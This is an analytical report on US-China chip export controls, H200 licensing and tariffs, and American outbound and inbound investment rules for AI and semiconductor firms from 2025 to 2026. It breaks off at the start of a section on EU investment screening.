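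Greer's statement is hard to reconcile with the suspension of the affiliates rule, which BIS had introduced for national security reasons. In the same week as Greer's remarks, Bessent announced the extension of the truce that kept the rule suspended. Both officials can be right only if the administration did not consider the rule an essential security control, or if Greer meant that the latest talks had not reopened it. Neither reading explains why the United States had agreed to suspend the rule in 2025.

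China also cited national security when it introduced its October controls, and it suspended them a month later. Its strong position in minerals gave it influence that the United States could not easily counter with tariffs. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and that its export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025.

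The two governments don't agree on what the truce covers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted by The Korea Times, said Chinese officials regarded any new American control as a violation of the Busan agreement. The Chinese Commerce Ministry made that complaint when the United States tightened its chip rules days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. It threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of the mineral ban a week later. Trump was asked before the trip about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, and he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

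The mineral suspension now runs 17 days longer than the truce. If the two sides fail to agree by 10 January, China's October controls and the American affiliates rule can both return. China would decide separately whether to stop selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

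## H200 sales to China, December 2025 to November 2026

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. He promised "conditions that allow for continued strong national security" and said that 25 per cent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, the chip at issue that summer. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

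The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Some officials also hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

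### Which chips qualify

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The table uses commonly published values.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? | In the range of the 25 per cent tariff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
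| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The MI325X is only 82 points below the TPP ceiling, so BIS probably chose the figure to fit that chip.

A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fall just below the ceilings, as it did with the H20.

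The 50 per cent volume limit also makes a model designed only for China pointless. The total TPP that an exporter sends to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The limit applies to each model separately, so half the TPP means half the number of chips. If American customers had received one million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China and Macau. It could not send any chips of a model that it had never shipped to American customers.

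### What the exporter must certify

The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, including models it does not sell to China. It must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

Compliance with the supply conditions could be hard to prove. In December 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than two million, according to anonymous sources cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. It had asked TSMC to make more, but said that licensed sales to China would not affect its American customers. Pillsbury (2026) reports that John Molenaar, chair of the House committee on China, warned the Commerce Department that a worldwide memory shortage might make the conditions difficult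 to meet.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List will use them, even remotely. It must also give BIS the buyer's procedures for screening customers, a description of the site's physical security, and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

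Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to check the certifications routinely, but its officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can verify the TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity by testing a sample of its choice from each batch. BIS said in its press release that the tests would also verify security, but the rule describes only tests of technical performance.

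The easier policy does not cover Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. The US reviews H200 exports to a Tencent site in Shenzhen case by case but still applies a presumption of denial to a Tencent site in Japan, even though American officials could inspect that site more easily.

### How the tariff works

Trump imposed the 25 per cent tariff on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers chips within two narrow ranges:

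- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 is in the lower range and the MI325X in the upper one. An H100 has enough TPP for the lower range but too little memory bandwidth, so it would not incur the tariff.

H200s from Taiwan must enter the United States to qualify for the easier licensing policy, and the importer then pays a tariff of 25 per cent of their declared value. ServerNews, again citing anonymous sources, gives a price of about $27,000 per H200. If that were the declared value, the tariff would be $6,750 per chip.

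Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, a refund known as duty drawback, but Trump's proclamation rules this out. Pillsbury suggests that importers might still avoid the tariff on H200s by bringing them in temporarily for testing, which American customs law allows without duty if the importer posts a bond. If customs officials allowed this for H200s, the government could lose the revenue Trump had announced.

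Most chips for use in the United States are exempt from the tariff, including those for research, repairs, start-ups, public bodies and data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of capacity for AI. In practice, the tariff falls mainly on sales to China, though Mayer Brown points out that it also applies to covered chips that pass through the United States on their way to other foreign customers.

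### Can the government charge for exports?

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbour tax on exported cargo. The government had defended the tax as a fee for using ports, but exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value regardless of how much they used them.

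The earlier H20 arrangement, under which the government expected 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China, has the same weakness. The payment would depend on the value of the sales, and Nvidia would get no service in return beyond permission to export. The administration could argue that a voluntary payment is not a tax, but that argument is weak if officials would have refused the licences unless Nvidia paid.

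The revenue share may also violate the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A share due after the sale might not count as a fee for handling the application, but that would be a narrow reading of a broad ban.

The 25 per cent tariff is easier to defend because it is a charge on imports, which the Constitution allows. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under Section 232. The importer also owes the tariff as soon as a covered chip enters the country, before anyone exports it.

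Opponents can reply that the tariff is in effect an export tax. The government makes the H200 enter the United States as a condition of the easier licensing policy, exempts most chips that stay and refuses a refund on those that leave. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said that the constitutional ban on export taxes covers duties imposed on goods because someone intends to export them. Opponents can also question the use of Section 232, since chips that leave after a short test do not clearly threaten American security as imports. A court would have to decide whether to judge the tariff by its form or by its combined effect with the licensing rule.

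A company that pays the charge would have the clearest right to sue, but Nvidia depended on the government for its licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has authority to take proceeds from licensed chip sales. It also reports that former officials were concerned about trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, because the United States had refused China's earlier attempts to negotiate on those terms.

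Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected to the sales themselves. In a statement from Meeks's office, they cited the Export Control Reform Act's policy of restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. The act largely leaves officials to judge which goods would do so, so this objection is more useful in Congress than in court.

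### Licences for 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to release normally confidential export licence data for H200 and MI325X chips. Companies had applied to send China more than 3.4 million of these chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent, across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

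Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post count cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. Most of the rest were AMD's. To export all 879,868 within the volume limit, the two companies would need to have sold about 1.76 million H200s and MI325Xs to American customers.

In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) had reported, citing anonymous sources, that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, directly from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo. Lenovo confirmed its own approval.

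The licence data support the figure of 75,000 chips, but a buyer could receive that many from each manufacturer. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tencent had approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and its subsidiary had approval for 75,000 from AMD. Didi, a ride-hailing company, had approval for 24,780 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. The records marked these orders "not shipped", which is consistent with the report in May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s.

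The approvals also included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All three, like Tencent, are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 rule excludes military users as export law defines them, but being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically exclude a company. Officials had reportedly recorded that each Nvidia and AMD allocation carried little risk of diversion, but the published totals don't show how they reached that conclusion.

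BIS said it had kept Congress informed of both approvals and rejections. Nvidia said the licensing process took more than half a year and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three anonymous people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia's account and The Information's could both be true, because a long process can still leave too little time to review each buyer properly.

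### Beijing's approval process

Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered making companies buy Chinese chips alongside H200s. In January Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By May the Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

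In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models).

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, took charge of approving each purchase. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported, citing an unnamed Financial Times source, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Most of the chips the United States had allowed them to buy had to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

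Ten thousand chips are enough to train a substantial model, though not one of the largest. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

Using imported chips for training while reserving inference for domestic manufacturers would help China's AI companies and leave its chipmakers most of the market. A leaked transcript suggests why China needed some imports. In it, DeepSeek's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a new model but received an allocation of 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

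Chinese companies still wanted more H200s than Beijing let in. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's anonymous sources. Small numbers of H200s also arrived through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complied with American export rules.

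### How many chips reached China

The published figures count different things, and some are much more reliable than others.

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | Official licence data | H200s and MI325Xs in export applications |
| 879,868 | 11 May 2026 | Official licence data | H200s and MI325Xs approved for export |
| "Very few" | 14 July 2026 | Official testimony by Kessler | H200s and similar chips shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong |
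| About 10,000 each | August 2026 | One anonymous source | H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent |
| About 10,000 each | November 2026 | One anonymous source | H200s obtained by several large internet companies |
| About 600,000 | November 2026 | Two anonymous sources | H200s stored in Hong Kong |
| $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia | Licensed Hopper sales to China |

Nvidia's sales figure covers its whole Hopper family, as Financial Express (2026) points out, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. If it all came from H200s sold at an average price of $27,000, Nvidia sold about 89,000 chips. Five companies with 10,000 chips each would account for 50,000. Nvidia could have sold the rest to other buyers or delivered them to Hong Kong, so its figure is compatible with the reported deliveries.

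The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are much harder to explain. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter. The gap may exist because Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips, since a company normally records a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods.

Chips sent to Hong Kong also needed American export licences. In July Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong was "trivial", Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. If the figure of 600,000 is right, almost all of those chips must therefore have arrived in less than four months. That total is slightly more than Nvidia's approvals up to May covered, although BIS could have granted others since.

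If all 600,000 chips had gone through the United States and incurred the tariff, the duty on them would have been about $4 billion, even though Beijing might never allow them into China. Nvidia described its shipments under the H200 programme as "limited". The anonymous sources may have been right that there was a large stockpile, but 600,000 is the least certain of these figures.

### Nvidia stops shipping

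Kress announced on 17 November 2026 that licensed Hopper shipments to China had stopped, and she left them out of Nvidia's sales forecast. Huang, the most prominent advocate of the sales, had left the company the previous week. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

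Beijing's import limits were already in force during the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips, so they explain the small volume of sales better than they explain a complete stop. The change of leadership and growing criticism in Washington may have persuaded Nvidia that the sales were no longer worth the political risk. But Kress did not say when the shipments had ended, so the timing of her announcement is weak evidence for that explanation.

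Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, so the company could afford to give them up. The US government would have collected at most about $600 million from those sales if the declared import values matched the sale prices.

Nvidia said it had stopped shipping despite having licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the existing restrictions on Nvidia's older chips were sufficient, so the administration was not planning to withdraw permission for the H200.

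## American limits on investing in Chinese AI and chip firms, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Congress decided against regulating American investment abroad. Starting in 2023, the United States tightened its rules on investment in privately held Chinese AI companies, even while it loosened its rules on chip sales. The Treasury Department then proposed to ban most such investment, a month before Secretary Bessent said that the restrictions on Nvidia's older chips were sufficient.

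### Why Congress dropped outbound review

FIRRMA, a 2018 law, gave CFIUS more power over foreign investors. Its first draft would also have let CFIUS review joint ventures abroad in which an American company contributed critical technology and helped its partner use it. IBM and other companies objected that export controls already dealt with technology transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers weakened or removed the outbound provisions after pressure from business and for other policy reasons. They reformed export controls instead.

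Export controls did not stop American funds from backing Chinese chip designers, and supporters of reviewing outbound investment kept trying to close this gap. In 2022 they failed to add a "reverse CFIUS", a case-by-case review of outbound deals, to a law subsidising chip factories. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a milder plan that would only have required investors to notify the government, but negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill.

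Lawmakers also disagreed about whether to restrict whole sectors or sanction named companies. A sector rule can cover a start-up that no official has heard of, but investors have to work out whether it applies to a particular deal. Sanctions on named companies are easier for investors to follow, but they are also easier to evade.

### The 2020 ban on shares in military companies

On 12 November 2020, President Trump ordered Americans to stop buying publicly traded shares and bonds of companies that the Defense Department had listed as belonging to or working with the Chinese military. The ban was to start on 11 January 2021. The list had 31 companies at first, and the department added the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020.

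The New York Stock Exchange changed its mind twice about whether the order required it to delist China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. It announced on 31 December that it would delist them, then dropped the plan on 4 January after consulting regulators. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told the exchange's president that he disagreed with that decision, and the Treasury issued more specific guidance. On 6 January the exchange said it would delist the three companies after all, and it suspended trading in their shares on 11 January.

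On 13 January Trump tightened the order to also require Americans to sell, by November, the shares they already held. The Pentagon added the phone maker Xiaomi to the list the next day. Xiaomi sued, and in March a federal judge suspended the ban on its shares. He found the evidence weak because it consisted largely of an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

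President Biden replaced the list that June. The Treasury took it over from the Pentagon and named 59 companies in defence or surveillance technology, including SMIC and Huawei. Americans could no longer buy these companies' securities, but they did not have to sell those they already held. In December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, a facial recognition company that was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, then completed it without American buyers and began trading before the end of the month.

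### The executive order of August 2023

Biden turned from listed shares to private deals on 9 August 2023, when he ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Biden's ban on Chinese AI investments will change venture capital* (2023) said that China had plenty of money and that "the thing they don't have is the know-how". The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* lists what an American investor can offer a start-up besides capital: prestige, management advice, introductions to talented staff, and access to new markets and further funding.

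According to Bauerle Danzman's *Statement for the Record* (2024), the United States was the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, but the flows had already fallen substantially. The Treasury consulted the public twice, receiving 60 comment letters in the first round, and its investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules rested on a national emergency that the President had declared, so a later president could have ended the programme alone.

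### Prohibited, notifiable and uncovered deals

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised in the United States, and anyone in the country. They cover purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures, new factories and some investments in foreign funds, but only if the company receiving the investment has ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau and works in one of the three technologies.

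The rules for an AI deal depend on what the company's system is for and how much computation was used to train it. The table combines the prohibitions summarised by Pillsbury with the Treasury's notification rules.

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for such use | Prohibited |
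| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other purposes | Notifiable |
| Intended for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable |
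| Anything else | Not covered |

Each system gets the strictest treatment that fits it. The limit is lower for models trained on biological data because they can be dangerous at a smaller size, for instance if they help to design a pathogen.

A common estimate of training computation for language models is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for the prohibition. An American could have invested in the developer of one of China's best models in early 2025 by notifying the Treasury, unless the model's intended use made the deal illegal. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10²² operations, and an investor in its developer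 would not have to report anything.

The rules for chips are based partly on export controls. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that designs chips in the stricter export category, such as chips as fast as the A100. They may invest in a company that designs chips like the H20 if they notify the Treasury. The rules also prohibit investment in advanced chip factories, some chipmaking equipment and chip-design software.

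Purchases of publicly traded securities are exempt, as are investments of up to $2 million in a foreign fund by a limited partner, meaning an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund. Larger commitments are also exempt if the fund agrees by contract not to use the money for covered deals. An investor who gets a board seat or other rights beyond the usual protections for small shareholders loses these exemptions. The Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

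### A hundred notifications and one penalty

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to National Law Review (2026). This count is a poor measure of how much investment the rules stopped, because investors do not report deals they abandon and may fail to report deals they should.

The first penalty was for failing to report a deal. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a robotics company in Shanghai. American investors must report notifiable deals made by foreign companies they control, and Amidi did not report this one. According to Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026), the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026. It announced the fine on 7 October.

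The Treasury did not say which provision covered the deal, but Legal 500's article suggests the one on robot control. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment appears to have been legal. The fine was more than twice the size of the investment. A small investor who misses a form can be fined far more than the stake was worth because the maximum penalty is the greater of twice the deal's value and a fixed sum of at least $250,000.

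### What the COINS Act wrote into law

Trump kept Biden's programme, although he dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In February 2025 he issued a policy memorandum favouring more restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Treasury's New Outbound Investment Security Program Rule*. On 18 December, ten days after he announced the H200 sales, he signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence bill.

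The act puts the division between prohibited and notifiable deals into statute for seven years. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at least five times the speed of sound, to the technologies covered, and extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Sanctions already prevented most American investment in several of these countries, so the programme still mainly concerns China.

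Two changes matter more for investors in Chinese technology. A company can now count as Chinese if a Chinese person or company directs it, even if Chinese owners hold less than half of it. Americans who make decisions at foreign funds will also have to report notifiable deals they direct there; previously they only had to stay out of prohibited ones. Congress had long argued over whether to restrict investment by sector or sanction individual companies, and the act combines sector rules with the authority to sanction certain companies with Chinese ties.

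Congress let the Treasury set the technical limits, so a future administration could raise the computing thresholds or move a technology from prohibited to notifiable. However, only Congress could abolish the programme before it expires.

### The proposal of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the COINS Act. It would prohibit covered investments in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's purpose and however little computation went into it. The act did not require such a broad ban. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered agencies in September to use that term. But the ban would cover much more than the most advanced models, according to National Law Review (2026).

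The proposal would also ban investment in Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS set the same limit for its export controls in December 2024, so the ban would keep Americans from helping to fund a Chinese replacement for the memory those controls restrict. The proposal would also ban investment in biotechnology, which the act does not name.

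### One start-up under both sets of rules

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen sells shopkeepers an AI agent that answers customers and reorders stock. The agent runs on an unmodified version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The start-up wrote the harness, the software around the model that lets it plan a task in steps and operate other programs. An American venture fund offers $3 million for a tenth of the shares and a seat on the board.

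Under the rules in force, the fund must find out how the start-up uses Qwen. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that a company using another firm's model is covered only if it develops the underlying model, which includes substantially modifying it. This start-up does not, so the fund can invest without telling the Treasury. If it had substantially modified Qwen, the fund would have to check the system's uses and training computation against the limits.

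Under the proposal, the harness alone would make the start-up a developer, because it extends what the model can do. A shopkeeper who used the agent only to run the shop would not be a developer. The investment in the start-up would therefore be illegal. It would still be illegal at $50,000 or less, because the new exemption for deals of that size covers only notifiable ones. Moving the company to Singapore would not make the investment legal either if the managers continued to run the business from Shenzhen, because a company can have more than one principal place of business.

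In one such case in 2025, the Treasury reportedly questioned the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders and an AI agent that relied largely on other companies' models (Torres Trade Law, *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors*, 2025). The proposal would largely settle whether the rules cover similar products.

### The Treasury's reasons and the objections

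The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", in a passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 supports this claim, since it was a leading model produced with a third of the computation that would have triggered the ban. The Treasury also says that end uses have become harder to separate. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose agent to shops can also sell it to the police.

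Both are good reasons to abandon the thresholds, but they do not show that the Treasury has to prohibit every deal. It could instead require investors to report all deals and ban only the most worrying ones. The Treasury has asked for alternatives that would serve the same purpose.

The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* reports an official estimate that the proposed rules would cover only about 200 deals a year. The Treasury started from around 300 investments over three years, or 100 a year, and roughly doubled that to allow for deals missing from its data.

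Investors had raised their main objections to earlier drafts. One association, quoted by Beacon Global Strategies, warned that much of the American money would still reach Chinese companies through foreign venture funds. If so, the rules would barely reduce China's supply of capital, though they could still deprive start-ups of American advice and contacts, which the Treasury considers more valuable than the money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for "crystal clear" definitions. The proposal is clearer about AI agents but creates a new problem for investors in funds. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) points out that buying into a fund that already owns a Chinese AI company may count as an indirect investment in that company, and that the Treasury says little about when it would.

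The exemption for publicly traded securities would remain, so an American could still buy shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange, provided the purchase brought no special rights and no separate sanctions applied. The exemption is consistent with the Treasury's reasoning, because a small shareholder gives a company no advice. However, a company that expects to list its shares is more attractive to early investors, including foreign ones who can later sell to Americans.

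China's Commerce Ministry called the proposal discriminatory on 24 October and reserved the right to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs*. The comment period ends on 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. The January 2025 rules remain in force until the final rules take effect, and the new rules would not affect deals already completed.

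### Why investment rules tightened while chip sales loosened

Commercial interests partly explain why the United States would allow chip sales to China but restrict investment in Chinese firms. Lutnick defended the sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. American investment in a Chinese chip designer may help it replace those products, so the two policies are consistent. This reasoning explains the limits on chip companies better than the ban on investing in AI developers, some of which would buy American chips.

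Chip controls also had a more powerful opponent than the investment rules did. The H20 restriction had cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and the company's chief executive could raise the matter directly with the President. American venture capital had been withdrawing from China since before the investment rules began, and the remaining investors had less to lose.

Chips were also more useful than investment in negotiations, because China wanted at least some American chips. But by 2026 it was reportedly telling some of its own AI companies to refuse American money, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*. The Treasury's proposal could still become a bargaining tool before it is final.

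Congress had written the investment restrictions into law and set a deadline for the rules, but it had left chip licensing to BIS. The Treasury therefore had to issue new rules in 2026, though this doesn't explain why it chose to ban investment in every AI developer.

National security does not easily explain the difference. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says in KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". Even if he is right, that is an argument for restricting both investment and technology transfer. The government's treatment of Tencent and Alibaba is particularly hard to explain. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies, which the Treasury wants to use to prohibit investments that now only have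 to be reported. Yet BIS had approved large sales of advanced chips to them, and Americans can still buy their shares.

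## Foreign investment in AI and chip firms since 2025

While the Treasury was restricting American investment in China, it was preparing to approve some foreign purchases of American companies more quickly. President Trump had set out both aims in a memorandum on 21 February 2025, *America First Investment Policy* (White House, 2025). European countries, China and India have since revised their own controls on foreign buyers, though not all in the same direction.

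### The America First Investment Policy

Under the policy, restrictions on foreign investors in critical technology, infrastructure and personal data "will ease in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. A Gulf state fund that wants to buy a stake in an American AI company therefore has to consider its Chinese business partners as well as the size of the stake.

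Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. He also welcomed passive investment from anyone, including Chinese investors, as long as the shares gave them no vote, board seat or access to non-public technology. The policy on passive investment changed little because CFIUS already did not intervene in most such investments.

He told officials to use CFIUS to keep other Chinese investment out of American technology, infrastructure, health care, farming and energy. He also wanted to strengthen the committee's authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying one, and planned to consult Congress about doing so.

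The memorandum directed officials but did not amend any regulation. In it, Trump said the government would stop using complex, open-ended conditions to clear deals by investors from adversary countries, and would generally prefer steps that a company can complete by a set date. This makes CFIUS more likely to refuse a deal if the risk needs permanent supervision, which could matter a great deal to Chinese buyers.

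On 2 January 2026 Trump used his existing powers to order HieFo, an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up a chip business. HieFo had bought the business from the defence supplier Emcore in 2024 for about $2.9 million.

### The fast track for known investors

The Treasury announced the fast track in May 2025 and called it the Known Investor Program. A foreign investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it had a particular deal to file, so that officials would already know the buyer when a deal came. The Treasury tried this out with a few investors in 2025, then published its proposed criteria on 6 February 2026 and took comments until 18 March. Mondaq's *CFIUS Takes Steps To Implement A Known Investor Program* (2026) lists three main tests for an investor:

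- It has notified CFIUS of at least three deals in the past three years.
- It expects to submit at least one more within 12 months.
- It is not organised or mainly based in China, Hong Kong, Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

Companies on the Entity List or with earlier CFIUS violations could not join. Applicants would also have to disclose their funds' investors and their frequent co-investors.

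Trump had promised the fast track to "specified allied and partner sources", but Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) says that the proposed criteria are not formally limited to particular countries. They give more weight to an investor's experience with CFIUS than to its nationality. A German chipmaker planning its first American acquisition would not qualify, while a Gulf fund with four recent filings could if it showed that it was independent enough of China.

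Members of the programme would still have to file their deals, and the Treasury says membership "would not guarantee a particular outcome", according to Mondaq's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The legal deadlines for reviews would not change. The main benefit would be a lower chance that CFIUS moves from its first review to a full investigation, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026). A seller with several bids might also prefer a buyer that officials had already vetted.

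Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the programme was still a pilot in September 2026 and that officials expected to launch it in early 2027. The participants are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot has made reviews faster.

### G42's stake in Cerebras

Gulf state funds have bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but the companies have published little about the terms. Cerebras, a Californian AI chip designer, had to disclose more about its deal with the Abu Dhabi company G42 when it applied to list its shares in September 2024. G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares and, as a customer, accounted for 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024.

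Cerebras and G42 first notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed CFIUS had no authority over such a sale. The review continued and delayed Cerebras's listing. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

The lack of voting rights is the only publicly known condition. CFIUS does not publish its decisions, so it may have set others. In separate negotiations over American chips, G42 had also promised to reduce its work with Chinese technology companies.

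The clearance came less than six weeks after Trump's memorandum, and the companies had restructured the deal under Biden, so it is poor evidence that the new policy made foreign investment easier. The terms match the passive investment that Trump said he would welcome. But a shareholder without votes can still have influence, especially if it is also the customer that provides most of the company's revenue.

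### The EU makes screening compulsory

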